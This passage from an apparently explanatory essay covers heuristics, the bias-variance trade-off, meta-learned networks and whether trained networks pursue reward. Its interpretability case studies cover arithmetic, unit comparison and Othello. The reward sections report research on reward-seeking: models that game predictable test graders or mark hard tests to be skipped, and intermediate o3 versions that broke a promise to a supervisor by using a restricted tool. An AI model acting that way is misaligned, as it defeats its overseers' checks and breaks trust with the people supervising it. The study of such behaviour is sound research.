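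Real environments often suit take-the-best. In 2013 Ozgur Simsek examined 51 data sets from fields such as biology, business and medicine, and counted the pairs of options for which a known condition guarantees that a rule of this type agrees with a linear rule. Two such conditions are noncompensatory weights and dominance, where one option is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. In the median data set, at least one condition held for 90 percent of pairs, and for 97 percent after Simsek converted the cues to yes-or-no form.

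These results explain why take-the-best loses so little accuracy by ignoring cues, but not how it can be more accurate than a weighted sum, since a rule that always agreed with the best one could only match its accuracy.

### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain the wins with a standard result from statistics. Imagine training the same method many times, each time on a different sample from the same environment. Its average squared error has three parts:

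error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the distance between the method's average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much its predictions vary from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict. A flexible method such as regression usually has low bias, but it has high variance when the sample is small, because it fits chance patterns in the data.

Suppose that two cues deserve weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Tallying gives each a weight of 0.5, so each weight is off by 0.1 and has a squared error of 0.01, whatever the sample. Suppose also that regression estimates each weight correctly on average, with a variance of 0.4/*n* for *n* training cases. Its expected squared error is then 0.02 with 20 cases, twice that of tallying. The two methods have equal error at 40 cases, and with 100 cases regression's error falls to 0.004. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018),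 in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, found the same reversal in real data on house prices, where take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases and lost to it with 100.

Some heuristics avoid estimation altogether. Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim reported in 2008 that experienced managers write off a customer who has bought nothing for nine months. This rule predicted future purchases better than a statistical model that used the same information and more. Take-the-best has to learn the order of its cues, which seems to be easy, although critics have objected that the heuristic looks simple only because someone has already done the hard work of ranking them. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, found that a few training cases were enough for substantial progress in learning heuristics of this type. Take-the-best also ignores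 the correlations between cues, whereas regression with nine cues has to take account of 36 of them.

### Is a good fit just an optimum under constraints?

Gigerenzer concludes from these results that researchers should ask which heuristics succeed in which environments. He argues that nobody can compute an optimum outside what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, where a person can list every possible state of affairs and every consequence. A lottery is a small world, but a picnic isn't, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Chess has a best move in principle, but neither people nor machines can check all of the roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, therefore reject the assumption that optimising models are the best way to study how people cope with uncertainty. *Cognitive success*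 gives a philosophical reason to study local fit, which is that no method of learning from experience is optimal in every environment.

Parpart and colleagues disagree about what the heuristics' success means. They argue that throwing information away is never optimal if computation is free, and that heuristics do well because they resemble Bayesian inference with a strong prior. A prior is an assumption about the weights that the learner makes before seeing any data. Their derivation begins with ridge regression, which chooses the weights *w* that minimise

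‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + θ‖*w*‖²,

where *X* contains the cues and *y* the outcomes. The first term measures the errors on the training data, and the second penalises large weights. In Bayesian terms the penalty is a prior that the weights are near zero, with θ = σ²/η², where σ² is the variance of the noise and η² the variance of the prior. Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the learner knows which way each cue points. As η shrinks, the prior overwhelms the data and every weight approaches zero. But a choice between two options depends only on the ratios between the weights, and those ratios approach 1. Equal weights are the same as tallying. As η grows, the prior fades and the method becomes regression with the signs of the weights fixed.

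Parpart and colleagues get take-the-best from a different prior, one that suppresses the correlations between cues. In the limit of a strong prior, each cue gives a separate prediction, with a strength that depends on the cue's validity. They then add a decision rule that selects the strongest prediction. If the rule instead takes a majority vote of the same predictions, the model becomes tallying. The strong prior therefore explains why take-the-best ignores correlations, but not why it relies on a single cue.

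They then tried priors of every strength on the 20 data sets from 1999, and intermediate strengths did best in all of them. The example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 shows why. A learner who mixes the two answers, giving a share *s* to equal weights and the rest to regression, has a squared error of *s*² · 0.01 + (1 − *s*)² · 0.4/*n*. With 20 cases the best share is 67 percent, and the error falls to 0.0067. With 100 cases the best share is 29 percent, and the error is 0.0029. At both sample sizes, the mixture has a lower error than either method alone. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2022) turns this idea into a practical method that shrinks regression weights towards the answer of a heuristic instead of towards zero.

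But the best share depends on how unequal the true weights are in the environment, which the learner may not know. Someone who kept the 67 percent share with 1,000 cases would have about eleven times the error of plain regression. Gigerenzer can therefore reply that the guarantee holds only for a learner who already has the right prior, and that in a large world nobody does. However, a rough guess is often good enough. An even split beats both methods at 20 cases and at 100. Predicting city sizes or house prices is also a task with known answers, so it makes sense to ask how well the best method could do. The evidence from such tasks favours Parpart and colleagues' argument.

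"Adapted" sometimes means no more than "optimal under constraints". If a researcher compares a short list of strategies and calls the most accurate one ecologically rational, the claim has the same form as resource rationality, with that list as the set of available strategies. But a researcher who claims only that a heuristic works well enough, or better than some rival, is not claiming that it is optimal. The mouse that backs out of dead ends fits the walled grid but isn't optimal there, because it reaches the corner in 14 moves when 12 would do.

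The two views can also predict different behaviour. An ideal learner relies less on its prior as data accumulate, so it should start to use the correlations between cues, whereas a person who really follows take-the-best will ignore those correlations no matter how much experience they have. Parpart and colleagues leave open which description fits people, and note that a heuristic could match people's choices merely because it resembles a more sophisticated strategy.

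On either view, a system's choices need not look like the result of optimisation. In an early version of take-the-best, a cue counted only if the answer was a definite yes for one city and a definite no for the other. Consider someone who knows this much about three cities:

| Cue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most valid | yes | unknown | no |
| Next | no | yes | yes |
| Least valid | unknown | no | yes |

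By this rule A is larger than C, C is larger than B, and B is larger than A. No ranking of the cities fits all three judgements, even though the person has one clear aim, to answer correctly. Consistent choices can also mislead an observer. Bullock and Todd describe animals that learned to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The animals then preferred B to D without further training, although both had earned equal rewards. Simple rules of association are enough to produce this preference, even though it looks like reasoning from a ranking.

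### Training networks on realistic tasks

Rational analysis requires researchers to build a formal model of the environment, and ecological rationality requires them to think of the heuristic. Both tasks are hard. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) tried to automate both with ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI).

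They first asked Claude 2, a language model made by Anthropic, to invent thousands of classification tasks, such as deciding whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein. Claude then wrote the data for each task, such as a food with values of 250, 15 and 20 and the label "healthy". Next they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, for 500,000 rounds. The network received the examples of a task one at a time and predicted each label from the examples before it. They trained it to maximise the sum of log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*₁…*x*ₜ, *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁), where *x*ₜ is the *t*-th example and *y*ₜ its label. After training they froze the weights, but the network could still learn a new task from the examples in its input. A network that maximised this objective perfectly would be the Bayes-optimal learner for its training tasks.

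The method depends on the tasks being realistic. Jagadish and colleagues compared Claude's tasks with 28 real classification problems and with artificial ones generated by a formula. A simple statistical classifier levelled off at about 75 percent accuracy on Claude's tasks and the real ones, but reached almost 100 percent on the artificial ones. They also used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all weights are equal, to measure how unevenly the useful information was spread over the features. It was 0.38 for Claude's tasks, 0.45 for the real ones and 0.32 for the artificial ones, so Claude's tasks matched the real ones only approximately.

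The resulting network learned somewhat as people do. In a 1961 experiment, Roger Shepard and colleagues had people sort eight shapes by six rules of increasing difficulty. On this task, the mean squared difference between the network's error rates and people's was 0.03, compared with 0.26 for an identical network trained on the artificial tasks. But the ERMI network stopped improving after four blocks of trials, while people kept improving on most of the rules until the end. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 15 experiments. In its replication of Shepard's study, ERMI gave the best account of an estimated 43 percent of participants' choices, but Anderson's rational model of categorisation gave the best account of 41 percent.

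Jagadish and colleagues' experiment on choosing between two options bears most directly on heuristics. Marcel Binz and colleagues had found that people change strategy according to what they know about the cues. People who know the cues' order of importance tend to rely on one cue, people who know only which way each cue points weight the cues equally, and people who know neither use a weighted combination. Jagadish and colleagues used a language model to generate about 7,000 tasks for each condition and trained a separate network on each set. The networks showed the same pattern as people, with Gini coefficients, which measure how unequal the cue weights are, of 0.34, 0.07 and 0.18 respectively. They describe the first network as a one-reason decision maker, which is generous, since weights of 4, 2 and 1 have a coefficient of 0.29 and using only one of three cues gives 0.67. Still, unequal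 weights can produce the same choices as take-the-best. The training objective was the same each time, so the differences in strategy came from the tasks. Networks trained on hand-written tasks for the three conditions showed the same pattern, which suggests that the structure of the tasks mattered more than their origin in a language model.

The comparison with people is weakened because Claude learned from human writing, so the tasks it generated may reflect how people think about foods and calories as well as the facts. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that the generated data may reflect human cognitive limits, in which case the network could resemble people without either having adapted to the real environment. But they found that language models asked to do the experiments themselves matched people less well than ERMI did, so copying from human text isn't the whole explanation. Training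 on measured data would be a cleaner test, but the collection of real problems they used for comparison is too small to train such a network.

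## What it takes for a network to optimise a goal

Jagadish and colleagues trained their networks to maximise a score, but that doesn't by itself show that the networks try to maximise it. People often describe reinforcement learning as producing agents whose goal is to maximise total reward, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) notes that even the field's leading textbook does so. If that description were right, every network trained by reinforcement learning would have a goal, and we could tell what it was without looking inside the network.

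The argument behind this description has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training selects for reward. Each update makes rewarded actions more likely, so weights that earn more reward tend to replace weights that earn less.
2. Pursuing reward earns reward. A network that works out which actions will bring reward, and takes them, will score well.
3. So training produces a network that pursues reward.

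The first premise is roughly true. Maier and colleagues give three reasons why training falls short of the best possible score: the network may be too small to represent the best policy, the training data differ from the situations the network will meet later, and training stops before it finds the best weights. The second premise holds for any network that can predict what earns reward. But the conclusion wouldn't follow even if training worked perfectly. If the mouse only ever met the open grid with the cheese in the corner, the fixed rule would have none of these defects. It would earn all the available reward without pursuing anything. The argument also needs the premise that nothing else earns as much reward as pursuing reward does.

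### The taste for sugar

Applied to evolution, the same argument leads to the false conclusion that organisms aim to spread their genes. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more copies of their genes, and an organism that deliberately tried to do this might leave many. But people rarely have this aim, and plants have no aims at all. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in 1992 that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness.

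*Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* illustrates its view with the taste for sugar. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and a liking for them led people to the food they most needed. Calories are now plentiful in rich countries, but taste buds haven't changed, so people eat ice cream that does them no good. Someone trying to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. The essay compares taste buds to a screwdriver, which exists because a designer wanted to turn screws but won't reshape itself to fit a different kind of screw. Similarly, the reward function helps explain how a network got its weights, but only the weights remain after training.

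Any machine that maximises something does so by executing instructions. It makes sense to say that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, maximised the value of its position, because its instructions calculated the value of positions and compared them. Taste buds don't maximise grandchildren in this sense, because nothing in them calculates how many grandchildren a person will have.

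Executing adaptations doesn't rule out having goals. The taste for sugar works by making people want sweet things, and someone who wants chocolate can plan a trip to a shop, then find another if the first is closed. This is goal optimisation, with chocolate as the goal instead of fitness. The corner-seeking mouse similarly pursues an outcome other than the one it was selected for. Evolution therefore shows that a system selected for X doesn't always pursue X, but a network selected for reward might still pursue some goal, and in some circumstances that goal might be reward.

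### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to neural networks in 2022, arguing that reward is not the optimisation target. He called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses the reward over completing the task when it can't have both. Even the cheese-seeker doesn't meet this standard. If an experimenter moved the reward from the cheese to an empty square, the cheese-seeker would still go to the cheese, because it plans using the cheese's location and has no representation of reward.

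Turner argued that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the mouse gets a reward exactly when it reaches the cheese, training can't favour a mouse that seeks reward over a mouse that seeks cheese. He also argued that an update strengthens the computations that led to the reward. Early in training, the mouse's network may compute something about walls and squares but nothing about the reward signal, so the updates strengthen the computations about walls and squares. By the time the network could represent reward, other computations would already control its behaviour.

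This last point is weaker for language models, as Turner has since accepted. They start reinforcement learning after training on vast amounts of text, some of it about AI systems and reward, so they may already contain computations about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen from the beginning. The argument about selection is also limited, because it applies only while reward depends on doing the task. A grader that runs a fixed list of tests on a computer program will also pass a program written to handle only those tests. When the task is hard and the tests are easy to predict, a model that anticipates the grader can get more reward than one that tries to do the task properly, and training will then favour the first model.

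### Why variety might favour pursuing reward

Defenders of the original argument can also appeal to the variety of training tasks. A list of turns can be enough for a network trained in one maze, but a network trained on thousands of kinds of task would need a separate set of rules for each. If it instead worked out what earns reward in each task, it could use the same method for all of them.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, express part of this idea in a formula. Suppose an environment has *N* different instances, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training has *P* bits of selection to spend, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. It can spend them on tuning rules, in which case they must be shared among the instances, or on building a network that searches for good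 actions as it goes. Building a network that contributes *x* bits of search in every instance costs *f*(*x*). The best *x* is the one that maximises

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 100 bits to build. Using all of *P* for search gives 10 bits per instance, however many instances there are. Using it all for rules gives 100 bits per instance with 10 instances, 10 bits with 100 instances, and 1 bit with 1,000 instances, so search gives more than rules when there are more than 100 instances.

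Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its assumption that every instance needs a different policy often fails. If the cheese could lie anywhere on the open grid, the mouse would face 600 combinations of squares, but one short rule would cover them all: move left or right until level with the cheese, then up or down. Variety favours search only if no short rule covers the cases. Moving the walls between episodes would come closer to meeting that condition.

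Training must also be able to produce a network that searches through a series of small improvements, and a partial search algorithm may perform no better than none. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bias towards simple networks could favour search even in a single long maze, because a general maze-solving method may be shorter to describe than the list of turns. A penalty on computing time would instead favour rules prepared in advance.

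The formula also doesn't specify what the network would search for. A mouse trained among moving walls might search for routes to the corner. The conclusion that a network would pursue reward requires a further assumption, that its training tasks have little in common except being graded. That assumption is implausible for the mouse but much less so for a language model trained on coding, mathematics and office work.

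### A model that sides with its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in intermediate versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A grader is any automated process that scores a model's outputs. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

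The researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader's preferences by training it further on invented documents, such as articles, that described those preferences as fact. Putting the same information in the prompt would be less reliable, because the model might disbelieve it or realise it is being tested. Changing one belief isn't enough to show that the model is trying to satisfy the grader. If the documents say that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and the model starts using them, it may be trying to satisfy the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like them, or the documents may have made that style more prominent.

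The researchers therefore trained two copies on opposite claims, and in both they set the grader against another authority, such as the developer. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap for a feature *f* as

(rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the developer wants the opposite) − (rate of *f* when they want the reverse).

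The gap would be 100 points for a model that always followed the grader and −100 for one that always followed the developer.

In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
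|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

In the early version, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because any text about promises draws attention to honesty. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. Across 14 coding evaluations with neutral stylistic features, the average gap in favour of the grader also tended to grow during training, though not equally in every evaluation. The gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient in general.

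These results suggest that reinforcement learning can move a model some way towards pursuing reward. They don't show that o3 would meet Turner's standard, because no one offered it reward in place of a completed task. They also don't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or for some other purpose. Cheating in training isn't sufficient evidence that a model pursues reward either, because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can learn the narrow trick of marking difficult tests to be skipped without reasoning about how its work is graded.

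### Search inside the network, or prediction from outside

Saying that a network "pursues reward" can describe what it computes, or how well someone can predict its behaviour by assuming it has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues use the first sense. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that it represents explicitly. A trained network that does this is a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching.

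Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective used in training from the objective used in the network's own search. For the corner-seeker, the training objective is reaching the cheese and the search objective is reaching (5,5). The fixed rule has only a training objective, since it doesn't search. They also define a behavioural objective, which a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Even a brick appears to optimise an objective that assigns a score of 1 to exactly what the brick does, so having a behavioural objective doesn't mean much by itself.

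Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. Suppose the mouse's network estimates how far from the corner each of the four possible moves would leave the mouse, then picks the best move. The network selects actions by their expected effect, so it optimises a goal in the broad sense, but people may disagree about whether comparing four numbers counts as search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general and precise definition of an optimiser. They also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

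The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if an observer can predict its behaviour well by ascribing that goal to it. He called this way of explaining a system the intentional stance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes it as a level of explanation for systems too complex to explain by their physics or design. Several ascriptions can be equally valid if they all predict the system's behaviour well.

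On the training grid, "it wants to reach the corner" and "it wants the cheese" both predict the fixed-rule mouse's moves perfectly. The mouse therefore has a goal there by Dennett's criterion, but not by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Once walls are added, both ascriptions make wrong predictions, and an observer has reason to drop them. So the two definitions agree more as the predictions have to cover more situations. They would still disagree about a table that listed the right move for every arrangement of mouse, cheese and walls, but that table would need about five billion entries (600 × 2²³, because each of the other 23 squares can be open or blocked). A small network that did well across all those arrangements would have to compute its moves more compactly.

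### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness as a property of a system itself. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes only how well the system fits the formal model a researcher has chosen.

In some of their examples, every action is equally good. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one looking for cheese. The same is true if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard say that technical problems like these are easy to address. For the grid mouse, an experimenter can choose grids, such as the walled one, where the candidate mechanisms would produce different behaviour.

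Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. It's unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food, and whether it would accept cream cheese, or cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. An observer can always add another condition to the description of the goal, and no finite set of observations will settle them all. This is a good reason to doubt that a goal has one correct description. But if an experimenter puts cream cheese in the grid, whether the mouse eats it is a fact about the mouse and doesn't depend on who is watching. The observer decides only which conditions to test and how to summarise the results.

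The formal measure becomes impractical with several agents. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. But as Rajcic and Søgaard say, failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a network, since different networks could implement the same goal in very different ways. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights alone. The classifier did no better than chance. But the networks only sorted points into classes and never chose actions to achieve an outcome, so the experiment provides little evidence about goals. Raw weights are also hard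 to compare, because in a network with a hidden layer, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the list of weights but not the behaviour. Activations are easier to compare within one network, and an experimenter can change them as well as read them.

Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse might search for cheese while internally representing only something yellow. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or to the red objects. We can observe where it goes in the new maze, even if people can still argue about what it was "really" looking for in the old ones.

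Rajcic and Søgaard are right that "goal" has no sharp boundary and that researchers should state their assumptions. They also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools. To choose between an environmental explanation and a goal explanation, a researcher only needs to know how behaviour changes when the environment, the training or the network's internal state changes, not a complete, observer-independent list of the network's goals. Four tests of the grid mouse provide this kind of evidence.

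### Test 1: change the environment after training

The experimenter freezes the weights and moves the cheese. If the mouse still heads for (5,5), its goal may be to reach the corner, so this result doesn't rule out a goal. If the mouse wanders aimlessly, we learn little about what it was doing in training.

If the mouse goes to the cheese wherever it lies, its behaviour depends on the cheese or something that looks like it. This doesn't show that the mouse plans, because it could reach the cheese on every open grid by moving sideways until it is in line with the cheese and then up or down. A further test with a yellow ball could show whether colour was the cue. Each test separates only the features that the experimenter thought to vary.

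### Test 2: block the usual route

If the mouse reaches the corner after the experimenter puts up the two staggered walls, it isn't relying only on the habit of going up and right. One extra rule could still explain a single success, so the experimenter should try many layouts. Each new layout that the frozen network solves efficiently makes it less plausible that the network relies on a stock of separate rules. If training included walls, success is weaker evidence, because the mouse may have learned the detours as habits.

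The mouse may fail only because it can't look far enough ahead, like the corner-seeker that plans at most eight moves. The experimenter can check for this by starting the mouse at (4,3), seven moves from the corner (two left, two up and three right). The corner-seeker now succeeds, while a mouse following the fixed rule still goes right and gets stuck.

### Test 3: retrain in a different environment with the same reward

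Anderson and Schooler couldn't raise people in a world with different demands on memory, but retraining a small network takes little compute. We can train one mouse on the open grid and another on the grid with the two walls, with the cheese at (5,5) and a reward of 1 in both, then freeze the weights and swap the grids.

If both mice learned fixed routes, the first gets stuck at (5,3). The second repeats its winding route on the open grid and reaches the cheese in 12 moves when 8 would do. It still earns the full reward, so an experimenter who counted only rewards would miss the mismatch. If both mice plan, each takes 12 moves with the walls and 8 without, regardless of where it trained.

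The reward function was the same, so any difference between the frozen mice must come from the training environment or from chance, through the random starting weights. Training several mice on each grid would show how much chance contributes.

But a mouse can have a goal and still fail in another mouse's environment. Suppose two mice are trained on separate open grids, one with the cheese always at (5,5) and the other with it always at (1,5). If each mouse learns to plan a route to its usual corner, both will fail when they swap grids, unless one happens to pass over the cheese on the way. In this case, the environment explains only which goal each mouse has. If both mice succeed after the swap, they have learned something that works on both grids, which could be a goal or a sufficiently general rule.

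### Test 4: alter an internal state that seems to encode a goal or plan

Suppose a researcher has found activations that seem to represent the destination of a cheese-seeking mouse, but might instead represent its next move. To find out which, the researcher records the activations on the open grid with the mouse at (1,1) and the cheese at (1,5), where the best move is up. The researcher then puts the mouse at (1,1) on the walled grid with the cheese at (5,5), and patches in the recorded activations on every turn.

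If they encode the next move, the mouse will push upwards into the wall and stay where it is. If they encode the location of the destination on the grid, the mouse should take a shortest route to (1,5). The shortest routes to (1,5) and (5,5) share their first seven moves, so the patch should not change the mouse's path until it reaches (2,3), where it should head for the top left instead of the top right. That result would be strong evidence that the network selects moves by where they lead, at least on this grid. It wouldn't explain why training produced a network with that destination, and the mouse might still rely on fixed rules elsewhere.

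A failed patch is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong activations or the patch may have put the network into a state that never occurs normally. With a corner-seeker, there is also no run with a different destination to copy, because it heads for the same corner every time. The destination may be fixed in the weights. Further training could change it, much as Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader, but it could also change other parts of the network. Training two copies towards opposite corners would help to separate the effect of the new destination from side effects that both copies share.

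## Networks that predict: arithmetic, board games and planetary orbits

Much of the detailed evidence about learned heuristics comes from networks that, unlike the mouse, don't act. They take in a sequence and output a probability for each possible next item, and during training their outputs don't affect the items they receive. Such a network's environment is its training data, and its training objective is to predict that data.

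Researchers have examined networks of this kind doing arithmetic, following games of Othello and predicting the orbits of planets. In all three cases, some researchers concluded that the network combines many partial rules (usually called a "bag of heuristics") instead of following one general procedure. If the environment explains these rules, it should be possible to identify and measure the regularity in the data that makes them work.

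### How a language model subtracts

Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models that had no extra training in arithmetic: Llama 3 in two sizes, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt was a two-number problem such as "226 − 68 =". They used only numbers and answers that the model handles as a single token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, so the model had to produce each answer in one step. For the smaller Llama model, this limited the problems to whole numbers up to 1,000.

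To find which components of the model matter, they replaced one component's activations at a time with those from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities shifted from 158 towards 38. The important components form a circuit in which a few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copy the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Layers of units called neurons then produce the answer.

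They checked the circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it with averages. The measure of success is

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything averaged) / (full model − everything averaged),

where each term is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The circuits scored 0.96 on average across the four operators. In the second half of the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for high faithfulness.

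Each neuron activates on certain inputs and raises the logits of certain tokens. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. This helps the model reach 158 but does not distinguish it from 157. Other neurons respond to features such as an even first number.

A made-up example shows how rules this weak can give an exact answer. Suppose one rule adds 4 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, a second does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three. If nothing else affects the logits, 158 gets a probability of 52 percent, and no other number up to 1,000 reaches 1 percent. Without the first rule, 158 would tie with 33 other numbers.

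Nikankin and colleagues listed types of heuristics based on the neurons' activation patterns. They matched a neuron to a type if the inputs that activated it overlapped enough with the inputs that the type covers. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator (200 in each of 16 layers), 91 percent matched at least one type.

Ablating all the neurons of one type cut accuracy on the prompts that type covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. The rules in the real model evidently overlap more than those in the made-up example. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers worked out which heuristics should apply to each prompt from its numbers alone, then ablated the matching neurons. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons from other heuristics.

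Prompts that the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than prompts it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Some failed to respond to inputs they should have covered, and others raised the correct logit too little.

Pythia's developers had published copies of the model from different stages of training, so Nikankin and colleagues could trace how the heuristics developed. They started at step 23,000, the earliest copy they found to be good at arithmetic, and ended at step 143,000. The heuristics built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that kept their role until the end accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution. Ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage, so there was no sign that the heuristics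 had replaced an earlier method.

A rule such as "between 150 and 180" reflects a regularity of arithmetic, which holds in any text where most of the sums are correct. An environmental explanation should also predict which ranges get their own neurons and which sums the model gets wrong. Testing that would require counts of how often each sum occurs in the training text, but Nikankin and colleagues compared the neurons with patterns in the numbers instead. A goal explanation does worse, because "the model is trying to get the sum right" predicts the answer 158 but not which sums will fail or which neurons a given sum depends on.

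### Comparing lengths in different units

Sasaki and colleagues, whose comparison of 110 cm with 1.2 m served earlier to define a heuristic, tested seven language models on lengths and masses. They measured how close each comparison was by its margin,

*M* = (log *r*₁ + log *s*₁) − (log *r*₂ + log *s*₂),

where *r* is the numeral and *s* is the size of the unit. With logarithms to base 10, the margin between 110 cm and 1.2 m is −0.04. The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was near zero.

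A model that converted units correctly but with a little random error would also struggle with close comparisons, so that pattern alone isn't evidence of heuristics. Sasaki and colleagues therefore tried to predict how strongly the language model preferred one answer, using linear models that were each given different information. The table shows how much of the variation in that preference each linear model explained for a small Qwen3 model on metric lengths. In close pairs, one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

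| Information used | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Random errors in conversion wouldn't depend on which numeral or unit was larger, so the last row is good evidence that the model uses these cues. The researchers also found parts of the activations that seemed to represent the differences in numerals and in units. When they replaced each part with its counterpart from another comparison, the model's answer tended to change as expected from the substituted differences. Substitutions based on other descriptions of the comparison worked less well.

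Sasaki and colleagues caution that neither method uniquely identifies the mechanism the model uses. Their results also concern answers given immediately, whereas a version of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing often converted the units explicitly before answering.

How well "pick the larger unit" works depends on how people use units. The test numerals ranged from 0.001 to 10,000. If two numerals are independent and spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, a length in metres is longer than one in centimetres 75 percent of the time. But people seldom write 0.001 m or 9,000 cm. If the numerals run only from 1 to 100, the length in metres is always at least as long. A model trained on text like that would gain little by converting units. Counting the measurements in a training corpus would show how reliable the cue is and so test the environmental explanation directly, which the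 synthetic comparisons can't do.

### Reconstructing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then become the player's. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on the whole history of the game.

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million weights. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), its training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves. The network receives only the list of squares played, without the board or the rules, yet *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 99 percent of the network's predicted moves are legal.

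Nobody in the training games was trying to win, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. An observer who assumed that the network wanted to win would wrongly expect strong moves, such as corners, which an opponent can never recapture.

The network keeps track of the board. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square from its activations as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time, while more complex ones reduced the error to 1.7 percent. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these were over 99 percent accurate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a complex probe might compute the board itself instead of finding it in the network. But editing the activations made the network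 predict moves that were legal on the edited board, which is evidence that it uses what the probes found.

The probes don't show how the network works out the board. In 2024 a team of interpretability researchers found a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule applies only to this part of the board. It doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it.

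The team found similar specialisation in how the network identifies legal moves. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, and neurons in the middle layers detected about 75 percent of them almost perfectly. The researchers thought the whole network was most likely a bag of independent heuristics, but they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

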